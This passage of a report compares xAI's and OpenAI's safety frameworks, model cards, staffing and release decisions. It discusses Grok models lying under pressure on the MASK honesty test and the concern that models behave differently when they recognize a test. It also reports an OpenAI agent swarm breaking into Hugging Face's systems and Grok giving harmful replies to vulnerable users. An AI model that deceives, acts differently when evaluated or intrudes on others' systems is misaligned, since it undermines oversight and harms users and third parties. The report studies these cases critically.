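A model could therefore lie on 499 of the 1,000 questions and pass. Grok 4.1 came close to that limit in November 2025, with a dishonesty rate of 49 percent when it reasoned before answering, up from 43 percent for Grok 4. Every question in the test pushes the model toward a lie, so these rates don't show how often Grok lies in ordinary conversations.

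xAI's reason for using MASK was that a tendency to deceive may make it more likely that people lose control of AI. That is a sensible reason to measure honesty, since people supervise AI partly by asking it what it has done. xAI also pointed out that good tests are hard to build, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. None of this explains why the limit should be one half.

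*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post in the newsletter AI Lab Watch about two weeks after the framework came out, objected to both the test and the limit xAI set. It argued that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning disaster caused by an AI with the wrong goals. This seems largely right, because a model that writes dishonest publicity when instructed to is being too obedient, whereas the fear about loss of control is that a model will stop obeying. A lower limit would have made Grok a more honest assistant but provided little information about that danger.

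In late August 2025, about a week after publishing the framework, xAI released a model that exceeded the limit. Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. xAI reasoned that the model was meant for agentic coding, in which an AI works through a programming task largely by itself, and not for general use. The AI Lab Watch post objected that the framework made no exception for particular uses. It also questioned why anyone worried about loss of control would leave out agentic coding, where a model acts with less supervision than in a chat. xAI could have shown that safety was its priority by giving something up here, but it didn't. Musk gave his deposition only weeks after the release.

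xAI has since changed both the test and its purpose. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) used a modified version of MASK in April. In July, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reported a dishonesty rate of 0.67 percent on a version called MASK-Rectified. (xAI now trades as SpaceXAI and uses that name on its model cards.) The new version doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model was obviously playing a role. xAI now treats the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

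Much of the drop from 49 percent to less than 1 percent could come from the new grading, which excuses role-play. Excusing it is defensible, because an actor playing a part isn't lying. But the exemption is awkward for Grok, because in the New York study it sometimes treated a delusional user as a role-player.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, five months before the deposition. The framework tracks three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research, which OpenAI calls AI self-improvement. For each ability, a model is rated High if it could make an existing route to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open up a new one. For biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic training create a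 known threat.

A model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI can release it. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

| | xAI (June 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
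| Dangers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Limits | "Risk tiers" that xAI doesn't describe | Two levels for each danger, described in words |
| Who decides on a release | Not stated; unnamed "risk owners" manage risks | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee |
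| If a model is too dangerous | No release until the risk is acceptable; xAI may limit features, restrict access or repeat the assessment | No release of a High model without sufficient safeguards; Critical models need them during development too |

OpenAI's policy also has weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group and make its thresholds measurable. Both criticisms are fair. A description such as "meaningful help" leaves room for judgment, and a company with a lucrative model to sell may interpret it generously. xAI's original approach was better in this respect because anyone could compare a score with the 50 percent threshold and see that Grok Code Fast 1 had failed.

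OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a rival releases a High model without comparable safeguards, though it has to announce the change. In the same revision, it stopped tracking persuasion as a danger, while xAI added harmful manipulation a year later. The institute lists OpenAI among four companies that have weakened or dropped promises to pause development when a model gets too dangerous. xAI isn't on that list, but it doesn't appear to have ever made such a promise.

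The two companies differ most clearly over AI that does AI research. OpenAI treats this ability as a potential source of catastrophe. xAI also tests for it, but presents the results as an achievement. In the "R&D Enablement" section of the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI compares models on tasks such as fixing the systems that train AI, and a higher score is better. xAI leaves this ability out of its list of dangers, which is surprising for Musk's company because many of the signers of the 2023 letter feared machines that humans could not control. xAI could reply that it covers the same risk under loss of control.

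### Model cards

Model cards are the main public evidence of whether a company applies its safety framework, and xAI has a mixed record of publishing them on time.

| Model | Release | Model card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Six weeks |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | Six days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None |
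| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | None found | |

Grok 4 drew the most criticism. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless", as Fortune (2025) reported a week after the release. "One wonders what evals they ran, whether they were done properly," he wrote. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Both men worked for competitors, but their complaint was easy to verify because the public had been using Grok 4 for six weeks before xAI published any account of its testing.

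When xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) did appear, it covered requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and requests about self-harm and the sexual abuse of children. So a month before Musk testified, xAI had published something about how Grok responds to suicidal users.

OpenAI doesn't always publish a system card on time either. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying the model wasn't among its most advanced. It published a long system card for GPT-5 on the day of its release that summer. As a precaution, it also treated the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering as High for biology and applied the corresponding safeguards. It has since published cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which xAI used as a source for rival models' scores in its own cards.

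The Grok 4.5 card came out six days after the model, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July. SB 53 requires a transparency report no later than the release of a new frontier model. Whether xAI broke the law depends on whether it had published the required information elsewhere by the model's release. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) was on time, but five days later the company corrected several results in it, including those for self-harm and lying.

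The apparent lack of a model card for Grok 4.7 is harder to excuse. xAI says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes detailed model cards for each of its frontier models. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes "an entirely new safeguard stack" and the best refusals xAI has measured, but gives only a few figures and doesn't mention a card. If one exists, it isn't easy to find. According to *xAI Weekly* (2026), a blog by the technology consultancy Big Hat Group, Grok 4.7 was still xAI's latest general release in late November, when Grok 4.8 was reportedly in testing.

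### What the cards tested

The cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 are much fuller than xAI's early ones, but they mostly cover coding and office work. xAI says the cards' main purpose is to describe what the models can do.

Some of Grok's safety results are good. On HackerBench, xAI's own collection of hacking tasks, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9 percent of risky requests, compared with 25.0 percent for GPT-5.5 and 35.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the three often refused legitimate work. This is some evidence for Musk's claim, but xAI wrote the test and could tune Grok to it, while OpenAI couldn't do the same for its models. Some of the requests are also "dual-use", meaning they may come from a defender or an attacker, and OpenAI may allow some of those on purpose.

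Grok 4.6 also recognized and refused all the dangerous biology and chemistry questions in two of xAI's internal tests. Grok 4.5 had missed 2.1 percent of the biology questions and 3.3 percent of the chemistry questions. If the tests are comparable, both models would have met the old limit of 1 in 20.

The results for biological knowledge are more troubling. Without safeguards, Grok 4.5 scored 65.5 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test and Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 percent. Those scores are about three times the expert average that xAI quoted in its 2025 draft, though the question format may have changed. xAI describes the models' dangerous knowledge as below its safety thresholds and says it offers "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". SpaceXAI refers readers to the 30 June framework for the definition of those thresholds, but the framework doesn't contain any.

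The released version of Grok has filters and refuses most such questions, so a high score doesn't prove that it is dangerous. xAI probably also intended the 15 percent in its draft for a model with its safeguards switched on. But if 67 percent is below the limit, readers need to know what the limit is. xAI's reassurance is also about trained people, who need the least help, while OpenAI's High level is about novices, who would gain the most from expert guidance.

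The companies also differ in what they disclose about outside testing. xAI says it gave third-party evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 and that they confirmed its cybersecurity results, but it doesn't name them in that passage or link to their reports. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI named outside testers, including METR and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, and summarized their findings. An evaluator that publishes under its own name risks its reputation and can object if the company misdescribes its results.

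### Independent grades

The AI Safety Index is the most thorough outside comparison of the two companies. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities and how it protects whistleblowers. Reviewers graded each company in six areas against absolute standards, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The December 2025 grades come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

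| Area | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 | OpenAI, December 2025 | OpenAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D- | B | C+ |
| Current harms | F | F | C- | C |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D | C+ | C+ |
| Existential safety | F | F | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D | F | C+ | C |
| Information sharing | C | D | B | B- |
| Overall | D | F | C+ | C |

xAI's overall score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 on a scale that runs up to 4.3. OpenAI also dropped a grade, but its score barely moved, from 2.31 to 2.28. xAI did worse in all four areas where it could still fall.

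The institute found no procedure at xAI linking a failed test to a decision about release, which made the company's limits "effectively non-binding". It also found large gaps in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on AI research ability. OpenAI narrowly led all nine companies in risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked more with outside testers. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so it graded the December version of xAI's framework and did not count the cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6. Those cards might have raised xAI's mark for risk assessment. The new framework covers more dangers but sets no public limits, so it could have raised or lowered xAI's framework grade.

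In January, the American nonprofit Common Sense Media reported in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) that teenagers could easily reach the full adult version of Grok, including companions designed for erotic role-play, and that Grok produced harmful material even in its Kids Mode. Two months earlier, the nonprofit and a Stanford laboratory had judged ChatGPT and three other chatbots unsafe for teenagers who want help with their mental health.

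The Singapore study of suicidal users comes closest to a government assessment of Grok, because most of its authors work for a government agency there. It is a research paper, not an official ruling, and it doesn't examine weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

### Suicide, delusion and sexual images

Both companies wrote their frameworks for catastrophes, so the frameworks leave out the harms in most of the lawsuits. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars' worth of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI sets a higher threshold of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither definition covers three million humiliating pictures or nine separate suicides, and hundreds of separate suicides wouldn't qualify either.

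A separate policy for catastrophes is reasonable as long as the company deals with everyday harm elsewhere. Both companies report self-harm tests in their model cards. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.5 either helped with self-harm or did not direct the user to support in 0.5 percent of test conversations. The rate for Grok 4.6 was 0.84 percent. The Singapore study, however, found at least five harmful replies in 82.5 percent of Grok 4.3's conversations.

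Part of that gap may be real improvement, because xAI's figures are for newer models, but part of it must come from the tests. xAI hasn't published its test conversations, and a model can decline to help with self-harm, give a hotline number and still play down the danger in its next five replies. xAI also released both new models to programmers and businesses first, and planned to add them to its consumer apps and X later, so on the day each card appeared, its figures didn't apply to the Grok that consumers were using.

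Neither card includes a test for delusions. The closest is xAI's sycophancy test, which checks whether the model abandons a correct answer when the user confidently states a wrong one. Grok 4.5 did so 0.01 percent of the time and Grok 4.6 did 0.04 percent of the time. These are excellent scores, but the test doesn't measure whether the model would tell a frightened man that nobody is coming to kill him.

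OpenAI went further in October 2025, when it announced that it would test new models for emotional reliance on the chatbot and for mental health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis and mania. It had already tested for self-harm. The change came two months after the Raine lawsuit and well after people had begun reporting delusions, so it is stronger evidence of how OpenAI responds to problems than of its foresight. When Musk testified, OpenAI had not yet made this change, and neither company had a published policy that dealt properly with delusions.

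The framework xAI published under SB 53 is dated 30 December 2025, when Grok was posting sexualized pictures of women on X. It presented Grok's presence on X as a safety advantage because xAI could watch public conversations and respond rapidly to risks. The framework didn't cover sexual images, so xAI didn't break its promise to respond rapidly. But xAI had the monitoring it described, on the same site where the pictures were appearing, and still took another two weeks to stop Grok's account from undressing real people in pictures.

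xAI did have a written rule on the subject. Its acceptable use policy forbids customers to depict real people in a pornographic manner. That rule puts the duty on the user, and a picture of a woman in a bikini may not break it. The child safety results in the newer cards don't fill the gap. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 refused every request in that test, but the test measures what they write, and they don't produce pictures.

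## Staff, resources and release decisions at the two companies

A company shows its priorities when a safety concern threatens a launch date or revenue. Both companies have sometimes chosen speed, but OpenAI put safety first in at least one major decision, when it gave up the release of a new model in September 2026 because of safety problems. xAI isn't known to have given up anything comparable.

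The staff evidence against OpenAI is stronger in form than the evidence against xAI, because two former OpenAI employees criticized the company under oath. This is partly because Musk's lawsuit let his lawyers question OpenAI's people, while xAI's engineers haven't had to answer similar questions at a trial. Most of what the public knows about safety inside xAI comes from one former engineer's lawsuit and from former staff who spoke to reporters anonymously.

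### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of its early hires and rose to a leadership post within months, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He worked on post-training, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant and teaches it what to refuse. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court, alleging that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns.

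Kim says he complained repeatedly that xAI was failing to prioritize safety. In the complaint, his lawyers argue that this failure "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They allege that his supervisor, xAI cofounder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safeguards he wanted and abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was to give a presentation on AI safety to the company's leaders. Press accounts give the date of his dismissal but not the dates of his earlier complaints.

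Kim lost his job in the same month as Musk's deposition. But Mullick (2026) reports in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* that Kim doesn't mainly blame Musk. Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored those instructions. If so, Musk may have sincerely believed what he said under oath and been wrong about his own company, and his instructions would have done little to protect users.

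California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, which is probably why Kim's lawyers wrote about unlawful acts and not just about danger. Kim has to show that his warnings contributed to his dismissal, and xAI would then have to prove that it would have fired him anyway. He doesn't have to prove that Grok was dangerous, so a verdict for him would be weak evidence that it was. It would be good evidence of how xAI treats staff who warn it, which bears directly on the company's priorities.

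Kim's complaint calls for caution because it is one side's account and he wants damages. The week before he sued, he also became president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI. He sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing, when bad publicity could hurt the company most. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) also mentions the canceled presentation, but it relies on the same complaint, so it doesn't independently confirm his account. Still, emails and calendars should show whether the presentation was about to happen, so Kim would be taking a risk if he invented it.

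Kim repeated his account at a New York City Council hearing on 16 October, according to Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*. He testified that he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons, and that the company had pressed him to bypass safety features. He also said his boss had told him that safety work was useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. Kang's article is a translation from Korean, so the exact wording of these remarks is uncertain. If the boss did say this, he thought the danger was too great for safety work to help, which is an alarming view for someone in charge of training a powerful model.

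Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a SpaceX government relations manager, told the council that she didn't know about Kim's dismissal. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, said afterward that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath. Kang reports no evidence for this. A lobbyist might well not know why an engineer left a year earlier, but by then his lawsuit had been public for four months and SpaceX could have expected the question. Neither company commented when Kim sued, and no court is known to have ruled on his claims.

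New Mexico also alleges, in its December suit over Grok's sexual images, that xAI disregarded warnings from staff, Vikram reports. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand the messages containing those warnings. Until it produces them, its allegation adds little to Kim's.

### "Everyone's job is safety"

Several people who had worked on safety left xAI around the turn of 2026, including Vincent Stark, its head of product safety, and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behavior. In January, CNN cited one unnamed source who said xAI's safety team had already been small compared with its competitors' teams. The source also said Musk had complained at a meeting about restrictions on Grok's image generator, shortly before Grok posted large numbers of sexualized pictures on X.

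In February, two former xAI employees also spoke anonymously to The Verge. One called safety a "dead org", according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", including in its image generator and chatbot, and thought Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged because safety means censorship, in a sense, to him".

Many outlets repeated these quotations, but they all come from two people who had left xAI and also thought it was failing to catch up with its rivals. "Zero safety" can't be literally true, since by then xAI had published results of tests for dangerous knowledge and self-harm. But the remark about censorship fits Musk's public complaints about political correctness and xAI's decision to sell "spicy" images, which makes it more credible than an anonymous quotation alone.

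The remark seems to conflict with Kim's allegation that Musk wanted safety testing. Both could be true if Musk wants Grok tested to see whether it would help with weapons and other catastrophes, but sees limits on sexual or offensive material as censorship. Others in the industry also make that distinction. Safety testing limited to catastrophes would not have protected most of the people Grok is known to have harmed.

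xAI had lost half of its founders when Musk said that a reorganization to "improve speed of execution" had meant parting with some people, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration*. He didn't claim that xAI had a safety department. MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026) takes its title from his reply to critics. He argued that a separate department would be fake and powerless, meant to soothe outsiders, and that Tesla and SpaceX make the safest cars and rockets without a safety team.

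Musk has a point that a safety department without the power to delay a launch may do little except make the company look responsible. Some of OpenAI's former safety staff have made similar complaints. But making everyone responsible for safety doesn't solve this, because somebody still has to run the tests and be able to stop a release that fails them. Safety was presumably everyone's job at xAI in July 2025, when nobody stopped a code update that led Grok to praise Hitler.

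The comparison with rockets also leaves out government regulation. SpaceX needs a federal license to launch, and Tesla's cars have to meet federal safety standards, whereas xAI could release a new Grok to millions of people without anyone's approval. SpaceX's own safety record is mixed. Its rocket is reliable, but according to Claims Journal, Reuters had documented at least 600 previously unreported workplace injuries at the company by 2023, including one death, and some employees blamed a lax safety culture. SpaceX has defended its record and says it provides extensive safety training. The injuries don't show that SpaceX is worse than other manufacturers.

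### Tighter controls at xAI

xAI has become more careful in some ways since Musk testified. In January 2026 it stopped Grok's public account from undressing real people in photographs, which must have disappointed some paying customers. It did so under pressure from regulators, as a Reuters headline that DevStyler carried put it. A company that acts only under pressure has weaker priorities than one that acts first, though the people in the photographs benefit either way.

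In May, xAI, Microsoft and Google agreed to give the US government early access to their models, according to a headline in Claims Journal. Early access lets government specialists look for dangerous abilities before the public gets a model. This is an improvement for xAI, although OpenAI had made a similar agreement in August 2024.

xAI also offered Grok 4.5 and 4.6 to programmers and businesses before adding them to its consumer apps. That order is safer for vulnerable users because it gives the company time to find faults. It may also have been a commercial choice, since businesses pay more.

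Someone at xAI must have run the tests reported in those models' cards, so the company still has people working on safety, whatever their job titles. It doesn't appear to have announced a prominent safety hire since Stark left. It may not have made one, or Musk may not want to publicize the kind of department he calls fake.

### OpenAI's closed teams

OpenAI created several named safety teams with their own leaders, then closed or reorganized most of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* and Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* trace most of this history.

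| Team | Its work | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much more capable than people | OpenAI closed it in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left |
| AGI Readiness | How prepared OpenAI and the world are for AI that matches human abilities | OpenAI closed it in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Keeping the company true to its founding mission | OpenAI closed it in February 2026, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, resigned that July |
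| Safety Systems | Safety training and testing of models | OpenAI put it under the research division in July 2026, and its head, Johannes Heidecke, left |
| Preparedness | Testing for catastrophic risks | OpenAI disbanded it in August 2026 |

Leike gave the best-known explanation for leaving, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He ran the work and spoke under his own name, so his statement deserves more weight than the anonymous accounts of xAI. Altman and Brockman answered that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). That is true, but it doesn't answer Leike's complaint about a lack of effort, because a difficult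 problem calls for more effort.

Brundage is harder to dismiss as a disgruntled enemy of Altman. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Brundage was among the first to sign the letter demanding his return, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. When Brundage resigned, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AI as capable as people, so his criticism covered xAI as well.

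Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's safety research on mental health, left about a year after Brundage, as the company faced a growing number of lawsuits over suicides. Gizmodo gives no reason for her departure, but the lawsuits were a good reason for OpenAI to try hard to keep her.

OpenAI's July 2026 reorganization put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, now vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told staff that safety work would get "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. This is sensible, because a team that sees a model only a week before launch can't change much about it. Critics say that safety staff who report to a head of research will find it harder to block what the researchers have built. They could both be right, in which case OpenAI's models would be safer on average, but the company would be less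 likely to cancel a launch when a model turns out badly.

Chen also admitted in the memo that "release cycles have come down greatly" while the demands on safety keep increasing, according to AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. OpenAI sets its own release schedule, so it bears some responsibility for the shortage of time.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that such descriptions weren't very fair. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* also quotes an unnamed former employee on OpenAI's safety procedures: "I could never really tell what we had promised". These reports gave Musk, who testified five months later, decent grounds for thinking that OpenAI had become less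 careful, but they were not evidence that xAI was better.

The end of the Preparedness team looks worst on paper, because the team ran the tests behind OpenAI's main safety policy. NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny* says OpenAI had hired a new head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic only that February. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) treats the closure as a hazard, but this is another of the monitor's AI-generated summaries. The tests may well have continued under Glaese. But Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported a spate of departures from the safety and alignment teams that August, so OpenAI may have had fewer experienced people to run the tests.

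Counting closed safety teams is unfair to OpenAI in one respect, because xAI doesn't appear to have ever announced teams like these that it could close. Musk's "everyone's job" approach also resembles Chen's integration. The main difference is that OpenAI still has a named executive with safety in her title.

### Testimony from Murati and Campbell

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024 and briefly its chief executive while Altman was out. The court saw her video deposition on 6 May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that Murati testified Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she replied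 "No."

Murati's sworn account is the strongest evidence that an OpenAI leader tried to put speed ahead of a safety check. She was in the conversation and was senior enough to know the rules. But she now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, and had a long and difficult history with Altman. Altman could have misunderstood the lawyers, in which case what he told her was false but not a lie. The episode also shows that OpenAI had a review board that its chief technology officer expected models to go through. Nobody has described a comparable board at xAI.

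Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher called by Musk's lawyers, testified the next day. She said OpenAI's safety teams had slowly eroded until she decided to leave, according to SarkariForms. Other witnesses that week said OpenAI had launched products without proper safety reviews, or without its board's knowledge.

OpenAI's lawyers then cross-examined Campbell about xAI. Musk had already tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of his own questioning, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). Campbell agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, NeuronFeed reports. She also accepted that developing highly capable AI takes a lot of money, but maintained that building superintelligent systems without proper safety measures went against OpenAI's founding mission.

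Her comparison carries some weight because it hurt the side that had called her and favored the company she had just spent her testimony criticizing. But it doesn't carry much, because she knew OpenAI from the inside and could judge xAI only from what it published and what she had heard. She also answered only after OpenAI's lawyers pressed her. Most other former employees haven't compared the two companies. They judged OpenAI against its own promises, which is a harder standard for a company that promised more.

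### David Robinson and the shelved model

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

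OpenAI releases a model, watches for problems and then improves its guardrails, a method it calls iterative deployment. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson argues that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as the systems get more capable. His main example is a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks largely by themselves) that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, where several independent safeguards have to fail before a mistake becomes a disaster.

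OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That doesn't really answer Robinson, who objects to fixing things after each failure. In OpenAI's defense, nobody can predict everything millions of people will do with a chatbot, and some faults show up only in use. Learning from failures is reasonable when they are bad jokes or wrong answers, but it is a poor method when the first failure could kill someone. xAI works much the same way. It rewrote Grok's instructions after both the South Africa and "MechaHitler" incidents, and restricted image editing only after the pictures had spread.

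Robinson made his criticism under his own name, and he knew the testing well because he had to describe it. His criticism isn't sworn, and it is hard to check because it concerns culture more than particular decisions. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. TechCrunch reported no connection between those dismissals and Robinson's departure. It would be inconsistent to hold Kim's dismissal against xAI before a court has heard the case but wait for the facts before judging OpenAI's dismissals.

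Five days before the essay, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The News International reports that the company also stopped training its most advanced models and warned more than 100 institutions about rogue agents.

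This is the best evidence in OpenAI's favor. Training such a model is extremely expensive, and rivals could win customers while OpenAI had nothing new to sell. The company also had a selfish motive, because another incident after the Hugging Face attack could have brought lawsuits and new regulation. It could expect to sell a repaired version later, so it may have lost months of sales rather than the whole investment. But companies usually have mixed motives when they make costly safety decisions, and OpenAI did accept the cost.

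OpenAI hasn't always put safety first. In August 2025 it brought back GPT-4o because paying customers missed it, although in April it had withdrawn an update that made the model too flattering.

xAI's known decisions in the months before Musk's deposition went the other way. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 with no safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. In August it released a coding model that had exceeded its own limit on lying. It may have held back other models without telling anyone, though Musk would have had an obvious reason to mention that when he testified.

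### Budgets and computing power

The most direct test of Musk's general claim would be to compare how much of their money, staff and computing power the two companies put into safety work. Neither company publishes those figures. xAI raised $20 billion in January 2026, according to a headline in Mullick's article, but outsiders don't know how much of it pays for safety.

Safety researchers need computing power because they have to run large models many times to find out how the models misbehave, and the chips they use can't train the next product or serve customers at the same time. When OpenAI announced its superalignment team in July 2023, it pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Because the pledge was based on the 2023 total, it would be only 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power if that total grew tenfold.

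Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI never gave Leike's team the computing power it had pledged and repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. xAI doesn't appear to have made a similar pledge, so outsiders have none to hold it to.

Published safety budgets would still need to define what counts as safety work. Training Grok to refuse a request for a nerve agent clearly counts, but training it to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company could double its reported safety budget by including the second kind of training. OpenAI has merged safety with research, which makes safety spending harder to separate from other spending, and separating them may be impossible at a company where safety is everyone's job.

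The public also rarely learns about launches that never happened. It knows about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI confirmed the decision. Either company may have quietly delayed a product for a month after a bad test result, or overruled an engineer who asked for such a delay. An overruled request tends to become public only when the engineer sues, resigns publicly or has to testify.

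## Musk's argument that profit makes AI companies unsafe

Musk also distrusted OpenAI because it has to make money. In the deposition he argued that OpenAI had neglected users' safety as it raced to sell its technology, and at the trial in April 2026 he blamed the profit motive more broadly. This is a fair reason to worry about OpenAI, but it doesn't favor xAI, which is also a business and which Musk agreed on the witness stand runs the same risk.

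### The missing premise

To support Musk's claim that xAI gives safety more weight, the argument would have to go roughly like this:

1. A company that has to make a profit is under pressure to sell AI before it is safe.
2. OpenAI has to make a profit.
3. xAI is under less of this pressure, or resists it better.
4. So xAI gives safety more weight than OpenAI does.

Musk argued for the first two premises but not for the third.

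According to Axios, Musk told the jury that people could stop AI from "killing us all" only by denying it to everyone who hoped to profit from it. He said the people building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities in all areas) should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns".

A milder version of Musk's argument is plausible, since OpenAI brought back GPT-4o because paying customers missed it, and xAI advertised Grok's "spicy" answers. Musk seems to have believed in 2016 that profit makes a company move faster, though he then saw this as an advantage. Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, quote an email he sent that year to associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company. He worried that OpenAI was falling behind Google's DeepMind and wrote that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong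 move", because the "sense of urgency is not as high". He told the court that he had only been speculating.

People also rush to build AI for reasons other than profit. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, doubted that anyone involved was acting out of "love of humanity". "It's power," he said in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026). If he is right, turning OpenAI back into a nonprofit would leave much of the danger, because a nonprofit's leaders can want power too.

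### The cross-examination

On 29 April William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, asked Musk whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said it "creates some safety risk", Bloomberg Government reported. When Savitt asked whether xAI suffered from that risk, Musk answered "Yes".

His honest answer meant that his argument no longer distinguished the two companies. He could still have said that xAI handles the pressure better, but he avoided discussing xAI in detail. SpaceX, its new owner, was preparing to sell shares to the public and was in a "quiet period", when securities rules restrict what a company's leaders may say about it.

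Musk's main objection was narrower. He said repeatedly that he had nothing against for-profit AI companies, only against turning a nonprofit into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too". That objection doesn't apply to xAI, which was never a nonprofit. But it is a complaint about a broken promise, and a company can break a promise to its donors and still test its chatbot well. The complaint is relevant to safety only indirectly, because a company that abandons one commitment may abandon others.

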